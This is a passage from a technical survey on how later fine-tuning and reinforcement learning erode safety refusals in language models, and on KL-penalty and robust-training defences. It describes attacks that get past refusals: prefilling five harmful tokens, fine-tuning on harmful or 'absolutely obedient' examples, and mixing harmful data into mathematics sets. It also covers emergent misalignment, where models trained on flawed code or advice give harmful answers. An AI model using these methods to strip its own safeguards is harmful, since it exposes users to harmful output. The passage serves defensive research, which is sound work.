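| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 14.3 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, programming | 14.3 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 9.9 | 15.7 |
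| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.9 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.9 | 50.3 |

Averaged across all models and prompt sets, the harmful rate fell by 3.2 percentage points with reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 with supervised fine-tuning. Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards maintains safety. However, the fall comes mainly from the two runs that began with the mathematics base model, which had little safety to lose. In the other four reinforcement-learning runs, the rate on I-BeaverTails rose by an average of 2.8 points. The 32B model's rate on that set rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, an increase of almost four standard errors, although its rates on the four smaller sets changed by at most 2.5 points.

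The comparison with supervised fine-tuning is also uneven. On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning raised the 32B model's accuracy from 13.3% to 16.7%, while the supervised models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. A model that learns much less may keep more of its safety tuning for that reason alone.

Cho and colleagues varied the algorithm, model size and task, but did not compare runs with and without a penalty, so these results do not isolate its effect. Their runs used a penalty of β = 0.0001 for 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model, so weak that it is unlikely to explain the results. Training on the policy's own samples, which limits drift even at β = 0, is a more plausible explanation.

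### Why mathematics prompts say little about harmful requests

The policy and the safety-tuned reference model both give refusals a probability near zero on mathematics problems, so a penalty computed on those problems has no refusals to preserve. The bound for old prompts gives no guarantee in this case either.

A change that looks small on mathematics problems can be large on other prompts. Suppose the reference model starts its response with "Let's" on 90% of mathematics problems and 2% of harmful requests, and that it complies with a harmful request whenever it starts with that word. Suppose training then raises the log-odds of "Let's" by 4, and the change carries over to every prompt.

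| Prompt | Starts with "Let's" before | After | KL(π ‖ ρ) in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem | 90% | 99.8% | 0.10 |
| Harmful request | 2% | 53% | 1.38 |

Only the first row affects the training objective. At β = 0.001, the change reduces the objective by about 0.0001, so a tiny gain in accuracy would offset it.

Real models need not generalise this crudely, but Qi and colleagues found a similar effect in supervised fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data. Ten gradient steps on dialogue summaries raised the rate at which it complied with harmful instructions from 1.5% to 22.1%, and ten steps on database queries raised it to 13.6%. After more than 600 steps, both rates were only slightly higher. The researchers suggest that the chat model had learned to open ordinary answers with a polite phrase, whereas the new data began directly with the answer. Correcting the first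 few tokens required large gradients, which may have disrupted refusals too.

Computing the penalty on old prompts, as suggested for preserving pretraining knowledge, would directly protect refusals if those prompts included harmful requests and the reference model were safety-tuned.

### Drift in later fine-tuning

Customers often fine-tune a model for their own tasks, so its developer may not control its later training. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained Mistral and Qwen2.5 models for safety, then fine-tuned them on grade-school mathematics with no penalty. They varied the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, and trained either all the weights or low-rank additions.

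Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as KL(fine-tuned ‖ starting model) grew, though larger models lost less. Most runs stayed within 0.3 nats per token, and helpfulness collapsed near that level, which the researchers interpret as overfitting. This limit is typical of ordinary fine-tuning, but staying within it does not guarantee safety, because 0.3 nats per token adds up to 30 nats over a 100-token response, enough to turn almost any refusal into compliance. The paper also does not specify which prompts it used to measure the divergence, so a developer cannot use the figure to determine how much drift on mathematics prompts is safe.

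Their remedy acts in the earlier stage. Instead of maximising the policy's average safety reward, it maximises the lowest average reward that any policy within a fixed KL distance could have. The worst such neighbour gives each response a probability proportional to π(y) · exp(−r(y)/λ), where λ is smaller for a larger neighbourhood. This reverses the formula for the ideal policy, because it favours low rewards. The resulting objective is

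−λ · log E[exp(−r(y)/λ)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ), with y sampled from π

Suppose one policy always receives a safety reward of 0.9, while a second receives 1 on 90% of its responses and 0 on the rest. Their average rewards are equal, but at λ = 0.2 the first term is 0.90 for the consistent policy and 0.45 for the second. The second policy already has a failure that later training can make common with little increase in KL, as in the one-in-a-million example.

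After fine-tuning on either mathematics or general instructions, models trained this way with λ = 0.2 retained more of their refusals than models trained with GRPO. Weaker learning does not explain the difference, because both learned the new task about equally well. The Mistral versions scored 56.2% and 55.5% on the mathematics test. The method also preserved other abilities. After mathematics training and then fine-tuning on code, accuracy on MATH500 was 64.5% with λ = 2 and 42.3% with GRPO.

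Later reinforcement learning for helpfulness reduced safety more, and it did so in every model. Responses became longer and gave more detailed answers to harmful requests. A smaller λ preserved more safety but made the models somewhat less helpful. Reward and harmful behaviour are correlated here, which Cho and colleagues' independence assumption rules out.

Sabbaghi and colleagues also found that safety training with a weaker reference-model penalty produced more durable safety, provided that helpfulness and entropy did not suffer. The reference at that stage is the less safe model, so staying close to it leaves less room to find a robust policy. A developer may therefore want a weak penalty while teaching refusals, then a stronger one in later training, with the safety-trained model as the new reference.

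The robust objective can respond only to failures that appear in training. With eight responses per prompt, a failure that occurs once in a thousand responses appears in fewer than 1% of groups. Replay can help with the failures that the objective misses. The researchers had the safety-trained model respond to 5% of the safety prompts and added those responses to the mathematics data. The robust model then kept more of its safety reward than models trained by the other methods.

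### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on, for example, code with hidden security flaws starts giving harmful answers to unrelated everyday questions. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) tested whether a KL penalty towards the original model prevents this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful code, legal advice, medical advice or security advice, and computed the penalty on the same data with a coefficient of 0.1. The table gives the percentage of misaligned responses, as judged by a language model.

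| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, penalty | Same domain, no penalty | Same domain, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty reduced misalignment on general questions by just over 90% in every case, although the trainer never computed it on such questions. It reduced the narrow behaviour less, by 31% to 62%. A 32B model showed a similar pattern. These results are consistent with the argument about mathematics prompts, because here the training responses contained the harmful behaviour. Learning it therefore required a large divergence on the training prompts, which the penalty opposed. Training on mathematics can weaken refusals without the model producing anything harmful on the training prompts.

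The protection depends strongly on the coefficient. At 0.01, the penalty removed most of the general misalignment from training on code but only 7% to 25% of it in the other three domains. At 0.3, it almost eliminated general misalignment but also prevented most of the narrow learning.

The penalty can also prevent a model from learning harmless tasks. One test redefined arithmetic symbols, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy on the three altered versions, while the penalised model scored 0% or 1%, the same as before training. But on questions in Faroese, a language with few speakers, accuracy was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The penalty seems to hinder learning more when a task contradicts the reference model's confident predictions than when the task is merely unfamiliar.

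Kaczér and colleagues also measured the cost in reinforcement learning, by training a 3B model with GRPO on grade-school mathematics.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.3% |
| β = 0 | 90.7% |
| β = 0.1 | 87.7% |
| β = 0.3 | 78.3% |
| β = 1 | 61.3% |

They did not measure misalignment in these runs, so the evidence that a KL penalty prevents it comes only from supervised fine-tuning.

Mixing in other data was often a better compromise. Kaczér and colleagues added 5% ordinary instruction data, choosing examples to which the aligned model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did. For the 7B model, this reduced general misalignment to between 0.3% and 1.5% and left the narrow behaviour intact. For the 32B model, the penalty protected better in three of the four domains but again suppressed more of the narrow learning. Kaczér and colleagues also cite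 work by Soligo and colleagues in which misalignment spread again after a little training without the penalty, so the protection may last only while the penalty is applied.

### Penalties weighted by position

A uniform penalty applies the same coefficient to every token, but safety tuning may depend mostly on the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues compared aligned models with their base versions on harmful answers and found that the KL divergence between their next-token distributions was concentrated at the start of the answer. When they forced the base model Llama-2-7B to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Starting the chat model's response with five tokens of a harmful answer raised its rate of harmful responses to 42.1%.

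A policy can lose its refusals while its average divergence from the reference model stays small. Suppose the reference model begins a refusal 99% of the time and otherwise answers the harmful request as the base model would. A policy that never begins with a refusal but otherwise matches the reference model has a KL of 4.6 nats, or 0.009 nats per token over a 500-token response. All of this comes from the opening, so the harmful answer that follows adds nothing to the penalty. A coefficient large enough to protect the opening may also block the changes that a new task needs at hundreds of later positions. Weighting the penalty more heavily at the opening avoids this conflict.

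Qi and colleagues tested the idea in supervised fine-tuning. Their loss multiplies the ordinary gradient for each token by

2 / (1 + (π/ρ)^βₜ)

where π and ρ are the token's probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and βₜ depends on its position. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. For a token that has become ten times as likely, the factor is 0.02 at βₜ = 2 and 0.89 at βₜ = 0.1. The loss slows further drift but, unlike a KL penalty, never pulls the policy back.

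They set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The table compares this schedule with uniform values of βₜ on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first two columns of results give the percentage of harmful responses after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, or on examples that present the model as absolutely obedient. The last two give performance after fine-tuning on harmless tasks.

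| Constraint | Harmful examples | Obedient identity | Summary score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 79.5 | 51.7 | 41.7 |
| Uniform, 0.1 | 86.2 | 41.6 | 51.7 | 39.4 |
| Uniform, 0.5 | 7.2 | 17.1 | 49.8 | 34.8 |
| Uniform, 2 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 42.5 | 2.1 |
| Weighted by position | 4.6 | 8.1 | 50.1 | 37.4 |

The weighted constraint gave better safety and task performance than the uniform value of 0.5. A uniform value of 2 was safer still but nearly eliminated the model's mathematical ability. The weighted constraint also depended on a warm-up that raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. Without the warm-up, 29.1% and 69.6% of responses in the two attacks were harmful, because the constraint's gradient is initially the same as in ordinary fine-tuning.

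The method has been less reliable on newer models. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) mixed 10% harmful examples into a mathematics dataset. For Gemma-2-9B, the position-weighted constraint reduced harmful responses on one benchmark from 86.0% to 42.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced them only from 94.5% to 80.0%. Qwen's mathematics accuracy was also lower with the constraint, at 56.0% compared with 81.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.

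Wang, Shi and colleagues weight the penalty by token instead of position. They identified 50 tokens, including "I", "cannot" and "but", that the safety-tuned model favours more than its base version does when answering harmful questions. In a test on news classification, a KL penalty over the whole vocabulary left 73.0% of responses harmful. Restricting it to the 50 tokens lowered this to 69.0%, and weighting those tokens by importance lowered it to 51.5%. Changing the reference produced the largest improvement, to 10.5%. Even a safety-tuned model becomes less likely to refuse once a harmful answer has started, so matching it gives little protection. They therefore mixed in the reference model's predictions when given the response so far but not the user's request.

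The best weighting also depends on how the model learned to refuse. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the concentration of safety tuning in early tokens to the training process. Once a refusal has begun, its continuation is predictable, so later tokens contribute little gradient. Different training can extend safety tuning to later tokens. Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on examples that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. This reduced the rate of harmful responses from 42.1% to 2.8% when the response was started with five harmful tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that preference training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100. For such models, a constraint on only the first five tokens would leave much of the safety tuning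 unprotected.

Reasoning models often write a long chain of thought before they answer or refuse, so the decision to refuse may come thousands of tokens into the response. A position-weighted penalty for these models would probably have to cover the reasoning about whether to comply as well as the start of the final answer. The experiments above tested position weighting only in supervised fine-tuning.
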